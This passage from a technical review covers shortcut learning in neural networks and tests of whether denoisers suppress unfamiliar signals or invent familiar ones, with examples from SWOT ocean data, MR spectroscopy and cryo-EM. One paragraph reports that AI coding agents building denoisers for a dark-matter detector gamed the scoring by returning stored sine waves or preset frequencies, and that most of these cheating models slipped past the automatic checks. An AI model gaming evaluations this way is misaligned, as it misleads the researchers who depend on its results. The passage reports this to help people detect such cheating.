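All four losses beat plain cross-entropy in every comparison. However, the figures are averages of only two runs, and the theorem about equal margins does not cover these networks because they had more parameters than training examples. On CelebA, changing the learning rate and the weight decay, which shrinks the weights during training, moved the worst-group accuracy of plain cross-entropy by more than 20 points. Puli and colleagues suggest that large values of both keep the margins from growing, much as margin control does.

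### Shortcuts as leading eigenfunctions

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, show that training with mean squared error (MSE) does not prevent shortcut learning, so wide margins cannot be its only cause. MSE limits the margin $m$ because, with labels of +1 and −1, the squared error is $(1-m)^2$, which is lowest at a margin of 1 and rises on both sides.

The analysis uses the neural tangent kernel (NTK). When gradient descent changes the parameters to correct the output for one example, the outputs for other examples change too. The kernel is the table of these influences for every pair of examples. In an extremely wide network, it stays almost constant during training, so the outputs follow a linear equation. Under MSE, the error then splits into independent patterns, which are the eigenvectors of the kernel. Each pattern shrinks in proportion to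 $e^{-\eta\lambda_i t}$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $t$ is the training time and $\lambda_i$ is the pattern's eigenvalue, so training removes the patterns with the largest eigenvalues first. An eigenfunction extends such a pattern from the training examples to all possible inputs.

Without the noise values, the stable feature and the shortcut from the linear task give two patterns, with eigenvalues of 100.6 and 0.36. The first is almost entirely the shortcut. Under MSE, the exceptions stay misclassified for about 35 times as long as gradient descent takes to fit 99% of the first pattern. A classifier whose training stops early therefore relies on the shortcut, although with continued training it would end up using only the stable feature, because no other solution has zero error.

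Lim and colleagues analyse a linear network trained on data that form round Gaussian clusters, most of which share the shortcut. Features that point towards larger clusters have larger eigenvalues, so the network learns them faster. They also have more influence after training. If the cluster centres are in perpendicular directions, the final weight on the direction of cluster $k$ has the size

$$\frac{\pi_k\,\mu_k}{s+\pi_k\,\mu_k^2},$$

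where $\pi_k$ is the cluster's share of the data, $\mu_k$ is its centre's distance from zero and $s$ is the average variance within clusters. With $\mu_k=1$ and $s=0.5$, a cluster with 90% of the data gets a weight of 0.64 and one with 10% gets 0.17. With $s=0.001$, both get about 0.99 or more. So the bias that remains after training depends on how far the examples spread around their cluster centres.

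Margin control does not remove this bias. Adding a squared penalty on the output to MSE shrinks all the weights by the same factor, so the boundary between the classes does not move. Adding a strong penalty to cross-entropy keeps the outputs close to zero, where cross-entropy is approximately $\log 2-m/2$ for margin $m$. The sum of this linear approximation and the squared penalty is, up to a constant, a squared error with a smaller target. Lim and colleagues prove that, as the penalty grows, the ratios between the weights approach those MSE gives.

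This is compatible with the theorem of Puli and colleagues because the data differ. In their task, one input value equals the label exactly, so a linear classifier can give every example the same margin. No linear classifier can do this when examples are spread around cluster centres. Real data are probably closer to the second case, so margin control should reduce reliance on a shortcut but not eliminate it.

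Lim and colleagues also measured the kernel of a pretrained image classifier, ResNet-18, on Waterbirds and CelebA. The shortcut labels matched the kernel's leading eigenvectors better than the true labels did. However, the team found these shortcut labels by inspecting the network's predictions. The result shows that the network learned something easy to learn, but not that anyone could have used the kernel to identify an unknown shortcut in advance.

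### A proof for a nonlinear network

The kernel account treats training as linear, which excludes much of what neural networks do. In *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026) avoid this simplification for one small task. Every input is a list of $d$ values, each +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two values differ and −1 if they are equal, a rule known as exclusive or (XOR). Neither of these values alone predicts the label. The third value is a spurious feature that equals the label except in a fraction $\lambda$ of the examples.

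The analysis covers a network with one hidden layer, trained with cross-entropy by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which here computes each step from a small batch of new examples. At first, the weights for the XOR rule and for the spurious feature both grow exponentially, but those for the spurious feature gain a large early lead. The network soon classifies most examples by the spurious feature with wide margins. Cross-entropy has almost no slope at wide margins, so these examples contribute almost nothing to the gradient, and the XOR weights almost stop growing.

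LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that this continues for as long as the network would need to learn XOR if the spurious feature were absent. By then, as $d$ grows, accuracy approaches 100% on the ordinary examples and 0% on the exceptions. The proof requires a sufficiently wide network, small initial weights, large batches, and exceptions that become rarer as $d$ grows, with $\lambda$ falling faster than $1/\log d$.

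If the share of exceptions stays constant, the network may recover. In simulations with 100 input values, it eventually learned XOR when exceptions were common enough, although some hidden units kept the spurious feature. In a simplified model of one hidden unit, the XOR weights grow at the rate $2\lambda(1-\lambda)\log\frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}$, where $\lambda$ is the share of exceptions. This rate is 0.40 with 10% exceptions, 0.09 with 1% and 0.014 with 0.1%. With very few exceptions, training may therefore end long before the network learns the intended rule.

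### Noise and batch size

Small batches make each gradient step partly random. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* argues that this randomness can steer a network away from a shortcut. In its model, training examples are players in a game. Each example pushes the network towards either the correct (core) feature or the shortcut, and its payoff is the drop in its own loss. The choice with the higher payoff spreads among the examples, and a few examples switch at random.

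In this model, training on the whole data set at every step leads all the examples to the shortcut strategy, while training on small batches leads them all to the core strategy. Both results assume MSE with a single +1 or −1 label and two separate, already formed subnetworks, one for each feature. The small-batch result also requires a large enough data set and a higher basic payoff for the core strategy than for the shortcut. Under certain conditions, noise in the data strengthens the shortcut, because the network memorises the noise instead of learning the core feature.

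The experiments used handwritten digits in two colours. The label was whether the digit was below 5, and colour was a shortcut for predicting it. Colour accounted for 25% of the variance in the pixel values and the digit category for 17%. The gradients of individual examples separated by digit category after training with batches of 128, but by colour after full-batch training. Test accuracy was 98.06% with small batches and 97.10% with full batches, but colour still predicted the label in the test data, so the difference is weak evidence about the shortcut. Adding random noise to the images increased reliance on colour.

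The XOR proof shows that a network trained in batches can still learn a shortcut. This is consistent with the game-theoretic result, because the proof requires batches so large that their gradients contain little randomness. Batch size is therefore worth varying when training a network, though no theorem establishes which value is safe.

### Changing the difficulty of a contrastive task

In the cases so far, the shortcut had an advantage because it was large or simple. In contrastive learning, an engineer can change which features have the advantage. This method trains an encoder, a network that turns an image into a short list of numbers, without any labels. The encoder must give similar outputs for two altered versions of the same image and different outputs for other images, called negatives. A common loss, InfoNCE, is

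$$-\log\frac{e^{s_+/\tau}}{e^{s_+/\tau}+\sum_i e^{s_i/\tau}},$$

where $s_+$ is the similarity between the two versions, $s_i$ is the similarity to negative $i$, and $\tau$ is a setting called the temperature.

Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021) prove in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* that this contrastive loss does not determine which features the encoder keeps. Under their assumptions (independent, uniformly distributed features and unlimited negatives), an encoder that preserves a given feature and one that discards it can both reach the lowest possible loss. They call the second outcome feature suppression.

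The temperature $\tau$ controls how much the hardest negatives count. If two negatives have similarities of 0.9 and 0.1, the first counts about five times as much as the second at $\tau=0.5$ and about nine million times as much at $\tau=0.05$. *MM-TS* (2026) notes that only the hardest negatives affect the loss when the temperature is small, which changes what the encoder learns.

Robinson and colleagues tested this on images that varied in colour, shape and texture. At high temperature, the encoder represented colour well but shape and texture poorly. At low temperature, it represented shape and texture better but colour worse. An encoder that relies on colour has difficulty separating images of the same colour, so training that concentrates on those images pushes it towards other features. The encoder then represents colour less well, because colour can't separate images that share it.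 Across 33 encoders trained with different settings, a lower loss went with better recognition of colour and worse recognition of shape and texture.

Their remedy makes the task harder in a way that adapts to whichever features the encoder is using. It subtracts a constant from $s_+$, adds a constant to each $s_i$, and averages the resulting loss with the original. This improved the recognition of all three features at each of three temperatures. The gain was smaller on photographs from 100 ImageNet categories, where accuracy rose from 80.4% to at most 81.1%.

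*Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?* (Xue, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) later explained why training so often reaches the encoders that discard features. It analysed a linear encoder with a related loss. Many encoders minimise this loss, but the one with the smallest weights drops the class feature if the output has too few dimensions and other features vary more. It also drops the class feature, whatever the output size, if the image alterations disturb that feature more than irrelevant ones. As in the widest-margin result, a preference for small weights decides between solutions that fit equally well. The paper does not prove that gradient descent always finds the smallest weights, but its simulations agreed with the theory.

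They also tested remedies on images with added random bits that made each image easy to identify. Widening the network, which also enlarged its output, raised class accuracy on CIFAR-10 photographs from 86.7% to 97.7%. On handwritten digits, adding a loss that used the class labels raised accuracy from 61.2% to 79.4%. Adding a reconstruction loss can also reduce suppression, but *Learning the Unlearned* (2024) considers this to require too much computation for very large systems. Robinson and colleagues also note that combining contrastive learning with an autoencoder has harmed some features.

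*Fisher Contrastive Learning to Mitigate Feature Suppression* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a loss that compares the variation between images with the variation between versions of the same image. The paper counts a feature as suppressed if no weighted sum of the encoder's outputs reproduces it exactly, so a suppressed feature may still be present in a form that a nonlinear network could read.

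### What carries over to denoisers

The widest-margin argument applies to a detector trained with cross-entropy, but not to a denoiser trained with MSE or L1. MSE and L1 give every output point a finite target, so enlarging a correct output makes it wrong. Margin control also does little to help an MSE denoiser, because a squared penalty on the output shrinks every peak in the ideal output by the same factor and does not restore a missing one.

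The XOR proof and the game-theoretic study cover networks trained to output a single value, +1 or −1. An engineer can use them to choose experiments for a denoiser, such as varying the batch size or the share of unusual training signals, but not to predict the results. The contrastive results cover encoders with many outputs, but those encoders aren't trained to reproduce a clean signal. These results are relevant to a denoiser built on a contrastively trained encoder, because the encoder may already have discarded a feature.

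The part of the kernel account that carries over directly is the order of learning, since its equations for MSE allow any number of outputs. A linear denoiser that multiplies each recorded value by its own gain $g$ is simple enough to solve exactly. If the clean value at a point has mean zero and variance $v$, and the noise has variance $\sigma^2$, gradient descent on half the squared error gives

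$$\frac{dg}{dt}=v-g\,(v+\sigma^2),$$

with $t$ measured as the learning rate times the number of steps. The gain approaches $v/(v+\sigma^2)$ at the rate $v+\sigma^2$. Suppose that each of the three familiar peaks is present in half the training signals, independently of the others, that the average signal has been subtracted, and that $\sigma=0.03$.

| Position | Peak height | Final gain | Time to close half the gap |
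|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.0 | 0.996 | 2.8 |
| 50 | 0.6 | 0.990 | 7.6 |
| 80 | 0.3 | 0.962 | 30 |
| 65 | none in training | 0 | 770 |

The smallest familiar peak takes about eleven times as long to learn as the tallest, so stopping training early can suppress a small peak that longer training would restore. Rare peaks are also slow to learn because, like small peaks, they have a small variance.

The trained gain at position 65 depends on its starting value. If it starts at 0, it stays there. A network that estimates the noise so it can be subtracted later, like the Raman network of He and colleagues, starts with a gain near 1 if its initial noise estimate is near zero. By time 150, when the peak at position 80 has closed 97% of its gap, the gain at position 65 would still be about 0.87. Both networks have the same ideal output, but the network that starts at 0 deletes an unfamiliar peak at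 position 65, while the noise-estimating network keeps most of it.

The second network keeps the peak only because its training is unfinished. A linear denoiser treats a peak and a noise fluctuation at the same point alike, so it also passes about three quarters of the noise power there. A nonlinear network could remove small fluctuations and still pass a value of 0.5, because no training recording has such a value at position 65. Whether it does so depends on its initial function and on how far corrections at small values spread to larger ones. None of these proofs shows whether the networks people train in practice behave this way, so an engineer has to measure it.

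## Testing whether unfamiliar signals are suppressed

An engineer can test how a trained denoiser affects an unfamiliar signal by adding one to a recording and looking for it in the output. Real recordings have no clean version to compare with, but the engineer knows the exact size of the added signal.

### The added-signal test

Let $y$ be a recording and $p$ a peak of height $h$ at position $j$. The gain of the added peak is

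$$g=\frac{F(y+p)_j-F(y)_j}{h},$$

where $F$ is the denoiser. Subtracting $F(y)_j$ takes away whatever the output already contained at that position. The test has five steps:

1. Collect real or simulated recordings with the noise expected in use.
2. Add an unfamiliar peak of known height, denoise each recording with and without it, and compute the gain.
3. Do the same with a familiar peak of the same height and width, at the same SNR.
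4. Repeat both measurements over a range of heights, positions and noise draws, and compare the average gains.
5. Move, remove or rescale one familiar peak, and check whether the output changes to match.

A network can pass this test at one noise level and fail it at another. The slightly blurred template matcher described earlier kept 92% of the unfamiliar peak at a noise standard deviation of 0.03 but only 4% at 0.5.

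In step 2, both versions of a recording should contain the same noise. The Gaussian restorer from the four-peak example halves every recorded value, so with noise of 0.5 its output fluctuates by 0.25 at each point. If an engineer measured the gain of a 0.5 peak from a single output, the result would have a standard deviation of 0.5, as large as the gain, and averaging 100 recordings would reduce this to 0.05. Subtracting two outputs with identical noise removes the fluctuation because this restorer is linear. With a nonlinear network, some fluctuation remains, so the engineer still needs to repeat the measurement.

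An added peak has slightly too little noise if the detector counts photons. *Simulation-Driven Deep Learning Framework for Raman Spectral Denoising Under Fluorescence-Dominant Conditions* models the noise variance at each wavelength as increasing with the signal, so a real extra peak would bring extra noise. The engineer can simulate that noise and add it too.

In step 3, the engineer needs to add the familiar peak together with the other peaks in its pattern. Suppose the engineer adds only a peak of 0.3 at position 80 to a blank recording and runs the ideal template matcher. One small peak hardly raises the matched-filter sum, so its gain is 0.02, and the familiar peak seems as suppressed as an unfamiliar one. If the engineer adds the whole three-peak pattern instead, each peak has a gain of about 0.90.

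### Suppression and ordinary shrinkage

At a noise level of 0.5, the ideal template matcher had a gain of 0.95 for the familiar peaks and 0 for the unfamiliar peak at position 65. The Gaussian restorer had a gain of 0.5 for all four peaks. These figures assume that the noise draw is zero. Averaged over many noise draws, the matcher's gain for the familiar peaks falls to about 0.83, because noise sometimes lowers the matched-filter sum, but its gain for the unfamiliar peak is still 0.

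The ratio of the unfamiliar gain to the familiar gain shows whether a network suppresses unfamiliar signals specifically. A low unfamiliar gain is not enough evidence, because the network may shrink all signals equally. The restorer halves every peak, including the unfamiliar one, so its ratio is 1. The ratio for the matcher is 0.

The two peaks must have the same size because shrinkage often depends on size. The denoiser trained on rare peaks at random positions passes 8% of a recorded value of 1.0 but only 4% of a value of 0.5, wherever the value occurs. An engineer who compared an unfamiliar peak of 0.5 with a familiar one of 1.0 would wrongly conclude that the denoiser halves the fraction it passes when a peak is unfamiliar. The same error can arise if one peak lies in a noisier part of the spectrum.

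Testing several peak heights helps to interpret a ratio between 0 and 1. A good denoiser may shrink a weak peak if such peaks were rare in training, but it should shrink taller peaks less because the evidence for them is stronger. The template matcher's gain at position 65 stays at 0 however tall the peak is. If the familiar gain is also close to 0, the ratio means little, and the engineer should use taller peaks.

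### Checking that the output follows the input

A network can output a familiar peak at the right height while hardly using the recorded peak. Changing one peak at a time reveals when this happens. The table gives the outputs of the two ideal denoisers for the three-peak pattern, again at a noise level of 0.5 and with no noise in the recording itself.

| Change to the recording | Template matcher | Gaussian restorer |
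|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 at 20, 0.57 at 50, 0.28 at 80 | 0.50 at 20, 0.30 at 50, 0.15 at 80 |
| Remove the peak at 80 | Still 0.28 at 80 | 0 at 80 |
| Halve the peak at 20 | 0.71 at 20 | 0.25 at 20 |
| Move the peak at 50 to 55 | 0.49 at 50, 0 at 55 | 0 at 50, 0.30 at 55 |

Halving the input peak at position 20 also lowers the matcher's other two output peaks by a quarter, although the input at their positions is unchanged. The restorer's output changes only at position 20.

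Some denoisers have failed this kind of test completely. In *Beyond a Better Score* (Ma, Venetoulias and colleagues, 2026), AI agents, which are language models that write and run code, built denoisers for a dark-matter detector. The denoisers had to recover a sine wave that physicists had injected into the detector. Some returned a stored sine wave instead of recovering one from the recording, and others could return only frequencies from a preset list. The best scores from two general-purpose coding agents were 14.4 and 14.7 on a logarithmic scale, while the true sine waves scored only 10.1.

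Automatic checks on the outputs missed most of these models. The checks required at least 25 distinct output values, a minimum amount of variation, and no single value in more than 95% of the samples. A stored sine wave can meet all three conditions. Of the 733 models that a later review rejected for these and other kinds of cheating, 616 had passed the checks. The review included running the same trained model on different recordings to see whether its output changed. The best model the review accepted from either coding agent scored about −0.65. A language model carried out the review and experts checked its verdicts, but Ma and colleagues have not yet validated the procedure on new models.

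### What average error and correlation miss

An ordinary test set contains few or no unfamiliar signals, so suppressing them barely changes the average error. If one test signal in a hundred has an extra peak of height 0.5 at one of its 100 points, deleting that peak every time adds 0.000025 to the average MSE. The crude restorer at the start already had an MSE of 0.000027 on familiar signals alone. Even on the four-peak signal, the template matcher had a lower MSE than the Gaussian restorer at a noise level of 0.5.

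Correlation can also stay high when a whole peak is missing, and it does not depend on the signal's size. In *Survey of Novel Deep Learning Architectures for Denoising Gravitational-wave Signals*, Raha and Kumar (2026) trained denoisers with MSE on simulated black-hole mergers. For three example signals at an SNR of about 20, their best network's output had a correlation above 0.97 with the clean signal, but the three-peak signal also scored about 0.97 without its smallest peak. They also report the squared error as a share of the signal's energy, which does reflect a change in size.

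They tested the network on some mergers outside its training range, including ones in which one black hole was 6 to 10 times as heavy as the other. Errors were modestly higher than for ordinary mergers at the same SNR. These signals still have the general form of a merger, so a network that had learned that form could do well on them. A test on 24 hours of real detector noise with no known signal was more informative. The output was close to zero almost everywhere, and the rare exceptions came almost entirely from glitches, which were absent from the training data. The network therefore does not suppress everything unfamiliar. However, this test can't measure the gain for the glitches, because nobody knows what each one would look like without the surrounding noise.

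### Writing on the sea

Oceanographers have used an added signal to test a denoiser for data from SWOT (Surface Water and Ocean Topography), a satellite run by NASA and the French space agency CNES. Its radar maps the height of the sea surface across a strip 120 km wide, in pixels of 2 km or 250 m. Oceanographers can estimate the speed of currents from the slope of the surface and the rotation of the water from its curvature, but computing either amplifies the noise in the height measurements. This noise is worse where waves are high.

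Before real SWOT data were available, Tréboutte, Carli and colleagues (2023), in *KaRIn Noise Reduction Using a Convolutional Neural Network*, trained a small convolutional network to remove this noise. The clean signals came from a simulation of the North Atlantic, and the loss was plain L1. On simulated data from another year, the root mean squared error away from the coast was 1.9 mm, 85% less than before denoising. It rose only to 2.4 mm with 50% stronger noise. On a global ocean model not used in training, it was 1.3 mm. However, this was an easy test of unfamiliar signals, because the global model contains only large and medium-sized structures, which are easier to separate from noise.

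A later version of the network processed SWOT's public data for more than two years. *Deep Learning Denoising of Real SWOT Sea Surface Height Observations* (Meis, Tréboutte and colleagues, 2026) reports that it failed in unusual seas. In very high waves, such as those around Antarctica, the network created false structures, smoothed out real ones and introduced errors of several centimetres. It also removed parts of internal waves, which travel through the layers of the ocean and slightly raise and lower its surface.

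Meis and colleagues attribute the false structures to the simulated noise. For this version, they had added noise from real recordings to simulated seas using style transfer, which copies the texture of one image onto another. They took the noise from a randomly chosen region, so a calm simulated sea could get the noise of a storm, and vice versa. The network therefore could not learn from these pairs how noise depends on the waves.

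The team then retrained the same architecture on more realistic data, in which the noise depends on wave height and on position within the strip. For the 2 km data, they simulated noise at 250 m and averaged it as the real processing does, which makes the errors of neighbouring pixels correlated. They also cut gaps into the simulated recordings using masks from real ones. For the 250 m network, they added a few pixels with very large errors, like those that rain can cause, so that the network would learn not to spread them.

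The training loss was

$$L_1(\hat{x},x)+2\,L_1(\nabla\hat{x},\nabla x)+2\,L_1(\nabla^2\hat{x},\nabla^2 x),$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the output, $x$ is the simulated true height, and the second and third terms compare slopes and curvatures. In a one-dimensional signal with simple differences between neighbours, missing a single-point peak adds 13 times as much to this loss as to plain L1, while a constant offset adds no more than before. The loss therefore favours sharp features. But it does not protect a doubtful peak. If the neighbouring points are known, all three terms are proportional to the absolute error at the peak, so the best output is still the median, and a peak with a probability of 0.3 disappears.

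The improvement cannot be attributed to the loss or the new noise alone, because the conference poster *DUACS SWOT LR L3 denoising improvements* (Meis, Tréboutte and colleagues, 2025) lists several other changes to the training, including a smaller data set, smaller batches and a lower learning rate.

To check whether the retrained network forces real data to look like its training simulation, Meis and colleagues added the word "SWOT" to real recordings, in letters up to 50 km tall with strokes a few kilometres wide. The network returned the word almost undamaged, and the part it removed contained no measurable trace of the letters. The result was the same with rounder, fainter and more widely spaced letters, which look more like ocean features. A conventional smoothing filter with a 20 km cut-off did much worse.

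No ocean simulation contains letters, so this is good evidence against strict template matching. It doesn't justify the team's inference that the network probably leaves other unfamiliar features unaltered, because the same network still removes part of the smallest internal waves. North of Madagascar, their striped pattern is visible in the removed part. In a simulated sea near Indonesia, the network removed some of the wave energy at wavelengths of 20 to 25 km and lost smaller contributions near 10 and 15 km. The letters survived because they were large and strong enough, so the test provides little evidence about weaker or finer signals.

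The fact that the network removes some internal waves does not prove that it suppresses them for being unfamiliar, either. The team's explanation is that the training simulation was too coarse to contain the finest of these waves. But the waves are also small and close to the noise, and the smoothing filter, which uses no training data, removed even more of them. Step 3 of the test could separate the two explanations if an engineer added an internal wave and a familiar feature of the same wavelength and height to the same recordings and compared their gains.

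### Reading the removed part

With a perfect restorer, the removed part $r=y-F(y)$ would be pure noise. One recording is not enough to check this when the noise is as large as the missing peak. At a noise level of 0.5, the template matcher removes the whole peak at position 65, but the peak is only one standard deviation tall in the removed part. Averaging the removed parts of 100 recordings of the same sample reduces the noise to 0.05, so the peak is then ten standard deviations tall. The restorer's averaged removed part would also clearly show half of every peak, so the engineer should again compare unfamiliar peaks with familiar ones.

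SWOT data allow this kind of averaging because the satellite passed over the same tracks every day in its first months. Noise changes completely from one day to the next, while large ocean structures hardly move. If the removed part were pure noise, nothing in it would repeat. About 10% of the variance in what the retrained network removed repeated from day to day, compared with 30% for the older version and 18% for the smoothing filter.

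Averaging the removed parts over the whole period identified most of the repeated content. Its small fixed spots matched errors in the map of average sea level that the processing subtracts beforehand, so in those spots the network had removed errors rather than signal. For the older version, the average also contained broad patterns that Meis and colleagues interpret as real ocean signal. A repeating pattern in the removed part is therefore a reason to investigate, though its source may be harmless.

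They also examine the covariance between the output and the removed part, using the identity

$$\mathrm{var}(y)=\mathrm{var}(F)+\mathrm{var}(r)+2\,\mathrm{cov}(F,r),$$

where $F$ stands for the output. If the network invents a structure, the removed part contains the same structure upside down, so the covariance is negative. The older version had a negative covariance at scales above 80 km, which agrees with the false structures in its maps. (Recordings of noise alone are a more direct test for invention.) A positive covariance means that part of the signal stayed in the output and part went into the removed content. For the retrained network it was positive at all scales and reached almost 15% of the recorded variance near 20 km.

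The ideal covariance is zero, but a network that deletes a signal completely also has zero covariance. At position 65, the template matcher's output is always zero, so its covariance with the removed part is zero. The Gaussian restorer's output and the part it removes are each half the recording there, so their covariance is a quarter of the recorded variance. Judged by covariance alone, the matcher would look perfect at the position where it deletes the peak. Meis and colleagues warn similarly about a filter that removes everything.

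Comparison with another instrument can also fail to reveal that signals have been erased. The team compared SWOT with the satellite Sentinel-3A at places that both had measured within an hour. The retrained network brought their measurements closer together, with a median improvement of 4 mm, but a simple smoothing filter did almost as well. Sentinel-3A cannot detect many of the small features that SWOT can, so erasing them from the SWOT data doesn't worsen the agreement and can even improve it.

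### Do denoised spectra give better estimates?

Many people use a spectrum to estimate how much of each substance is present. In *Denoising single MR spectra by deep learning*, Dziadosz, Rizzo and colleagues (2023) asked whether denoising makes these estimates more certain or only cleans the parts of the spectrum that contain no signal. They studied magnetic resonance spectroscopy, which measures chemicals in living tissue. Using simulated brain spectra with 16 substances, most in amounts between zero and twice the healthy level, they trained two denoisers. One took the plain spectrum as input, and the other took a spectrogram, which shows how the frequencies change over time.

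Their first evaluation divided the size of the remaining error by the size of the original noise. For noisy spectra, this score fell to about 0.1 over the full range, which suggests a tenfold improvement. They then weighted each point by the height of the true signal. With this weighting, the spectrogram network's score approached 1 for the cleaner spectra, so it removed almost no noise at the peaks. The plain-spectrum network still seemed to reduce the noise at the peaks by a factor of two or three.

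In the second evaluation, a conventional fitting program estimated the amounts from the noisy and the denoised spectra. The estimates from noisy spectra followed a line with a slope close to 1 when plotted against the true amounts. The slope was smaller for the denoised spectra in almost every case, because denoising had pulled the estimates towards the average amount in the training data. The effect was strongest for substances with weak signals. Both networks had this bias, including the one whose weighted score looked good.

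For the third evaluation, Dziadosz and colleagues replaced the fitting program with neural networks that estimate the amounts. The bias appeared again, even when the networks worked from the original noisy spectra. Overall, the networks did worse than conventional fitting of those spectra.

The slope measures how much of a change in the true amount appears in the estimate, and average error can hide a low slope. For example, suppose the true amounts are spread evenly between 0 and 2, where 1 is healthy, and the fit to a noisy spectrum has a standard error of 0.58. The linear correction with the lowest MSE then has a slope of 0.5. On average, it turns an amount of 2 into 1.5 and an amount of 0 into 0.5. The root mean squared error falls from 0.58 to 0.41, but abnormalities now look half as large on average.

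Estimation theory predicts that something like this must happen. The Cramér–Rao bound is the smallest variance that any unbiased estimate can have, given a correct model of the data. For a single spectrum with known peak shapes and random, uncorrelated noise, ordinary least-squares fitting reaches this bound. A denoiser can reduce the variance further only by introducing bias or using additional knowledge. In this study, that knowledge was the range of amounts in the training data, which does not help with a patient whose values are unusual.

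All 16 substances appeared in the training data, so the study measures how denoising distorts unusual amounts of familiar substances, not whether it suppresses unfamiliar ones. It also covers only simulated spectra and two networks, though Dziadosz and colleagues expect similar bias in other denoisers of single spectra. Denoising did prevent some wildly excessive estimates for weak substances. Dziadosz and colleagues consider it useful for display, and their criticism doesn't cover methods that denoise many related spectra together.

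### Counting missing and artificial peaks

When a chemist mainly needs to know which peaks are present, a test can count them. *Simulation-Driven Deep Learning Framework for Raman Spectral Denoising Under Fluorescence-Dominant Conditions* applies a standard peak finder to the clean and the denoised spectrum. Two peaks match if they lie within 6 cm⁻¹ of each other. The missing-peak ratio is the fraction of true peaks without a match. The artefact ratio is the number of unmatched peaks in the denoised spectrum divided by the number of true peaks. The study also averages the errors in height and position over the matched peaks.

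The study varies a sensitivity setting called prominence, roughly how far a peak must rise above its surroundings to count. At every setting, the network had lower missing-peak and artefact ratios than polynomial fitting, a conventional way to subtract the background. Its errors in height were also smaller, while the two methods had similar errors in position.

The two ratios belong together because a completely flat output has no artificial peaks but misses all the real ones. Something similar happened with polynomial fitting at high prominence settings, where its artefact ratio fell while its missing-peak ratio rose sharply. The average height error has a similar weakness because it includes only matched peaks, not those the denoiser has lost.

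The test spectra were new, but they came from the same program as the training spectra, which generated up to 30 peaks at random positions. A separate test used 1,000 artificial skin spectra, which mix the measured spectra of seven components such as collagen and water. The network had not trained on any of these. A least-squares fit then estimated the amount of each component. At an SNR (the height of the tallest peak relative to the noise there) of 7 or less, the mean squared error of the estimates was 0.0300 with the network and 0.0335 with polynomial fitting. At higher SNR, it was 0.0124 with the network and 0.0284 with polynomial fitting.

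This is consistent with the results for magnetic resonance spectra, where the fitting program used the known shape of everything except the noise. The skin spectra also contained an unknown fluorescent background, and the network was compared with a rather crude method of removing it.

An overall count of missing peaks is not enough to reveal the suppression of unfamiliar signals. In the four-peak example, if the peak finder ignores everything below 0.2, the Gaussian restorer loses the familiar peak at 80, which it has shrunk from 0.3 to 0.15, and the template matcher loses the unfamiliar peak at 65. Both have a missing-peak ratio of one in four. Counting familiar and unfamiliar peaks separately would distinguish them. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 would too, because the restorer would then miss no peaks and the matcher would still miss the one at 65.

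## Testing whether familiar signals are invented

A template matcher can also return a familiar pattern when the recording contains only noise. To test for this, an engineer can denoise blank recordings, whose true signal is zero, so any structure in the output is a hallucination. If half the training signals are the three-peak pattern and half are blank, the ideal denoiser at a noise level of 0.5 returns the pattern at more than half its true height for about one blank recording in nine.

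### Einstein from noise

Structural biologists ran into this problem with methods much simpler than neural networks. Cryo-electron microscopy (cryo-EM) determines a molecule's shape from many very noisy images. Researchers often align each image to a template of the expected shape, then average the images to reduce the noise. After a team published the structure of an HIV molecule in 2013, other researchers disputed whether the team's images contained the molecule or only noise. Aligning images of pure noise to a portrait of Einstein and averaging them produces an image that resembles the portrait. This demonstration, called "Einstein from noise", was central to the dispute.

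A one-dimensional version shows why. Suppose the template is a single peak at position 50, and each recording is 100 points of noise with standard deviation 0.5. The best alignment shifts the recording until its highest point is at position 50, and points that leave one end re-enter at the other. The highest of the 100 values is about 1.25 on average. The average of many aligned recordings therefore has a peak of about 1.25 at position 50 and is almost flat elsewhere. Averaging more recordings smooths the flat part but does not lower the peak.

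The same happens with any template $x$ that is not flat. If $n$ is a noise recording, $T_\ell x$ is the template shifted by $\ell$ points and $\hat{x}$ is the average of the aligned recordings, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\langle\hat{x},x\rangle=\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_\ell\,\langle n,T_\ell x\rangle\Big]>0,$$

where the angle brackets stand for the matched filter's sum. For any one shift chosen in advance, the sum averages zero. But the alignment chooses the shift with the largest sum for each recording, and the largest of several such sums is positive on average.

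Balanov, Huleihel and Bendory (2026), in *Einstein from Noise*, calculate how close the resemblance becomes. Any signal is a sum of sine waves, each with a strength and a phase. The phase sets where the wave's crests lie. For white Gaussian noise, the phases in the average converge to the template's phases, and their mean squared error falls in inverse proportion to the number of recordings. The strengths need not match the template's, but a viewer still recognises the portrait because the phases largely determine where its edges and contours lie. With other kinds of noise, the phases may not converge, but Balanov and colleagues prove that the average still correlates positively with the template.

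The average can stay biased even when the data contain a weak real signal. Yin and Ling (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of the Structure from Noise Phenomenon in Generalized Procrustes Problems*, study sets of points that researchers align by rotation instead of by shifting. More observations reduce the random fluctuations around the biased average but don't remove the bias. If the template's rank is at least the dimension of the observations, a weak signal changes the average roughly in proportion to the square of its amplitude, so a signal ten times weaker has about a hundredth of the effect.

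### Bias from selecting recordings

Discarding recordings that match the template poorly creates a similar illusion, even if the recordings are not aligned. Suppose a researcher applies the matched filter for the three-peak pattern to blank recordings with noise of 0.5, and keeps the roughly 11% whose sum exceeds the usual threshold of 0.725. The average of these recordings has peaks of 0.70, 0.42 and 0.21 at positions 20, 50 and 80 and is zero everywhere else, because a blank recording passes only if its noise resembles the pattern.

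*Structure from Noise* (Balanov, Zabatani and Bendory, 2026) analyses this bias in the step of cryo-EM where software picks out small patches that may contain a molecule. When the patches are white noise and the threshold for matching a template is high, sorting the selected patches into classes and averaging each class gives scaled copies of the templates, whereas alignment alone generally reproduces only their phases. A stricter threshold therefore lets through fewer patches of noise, but those that pass look more like the template.

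Networks that select patches can introduce the same bias. Balanov and colleagues gave pure noise to Topaz, a widely used neural-network picker, and the average of the patches it selected had a faint round feature in the centre. They had lowered the minimum predicted probability for accepting a patch from the default 0.5 to 0.25, as users also do with difficult data. They split the noise images into two halves and reconstructed a three-dimensional shape from each. The two shapes agreed well, although neither half contained a molecule. Agreement between independent halves is a standard check in cryo-EM, but it cannot detect an error that both halves share.

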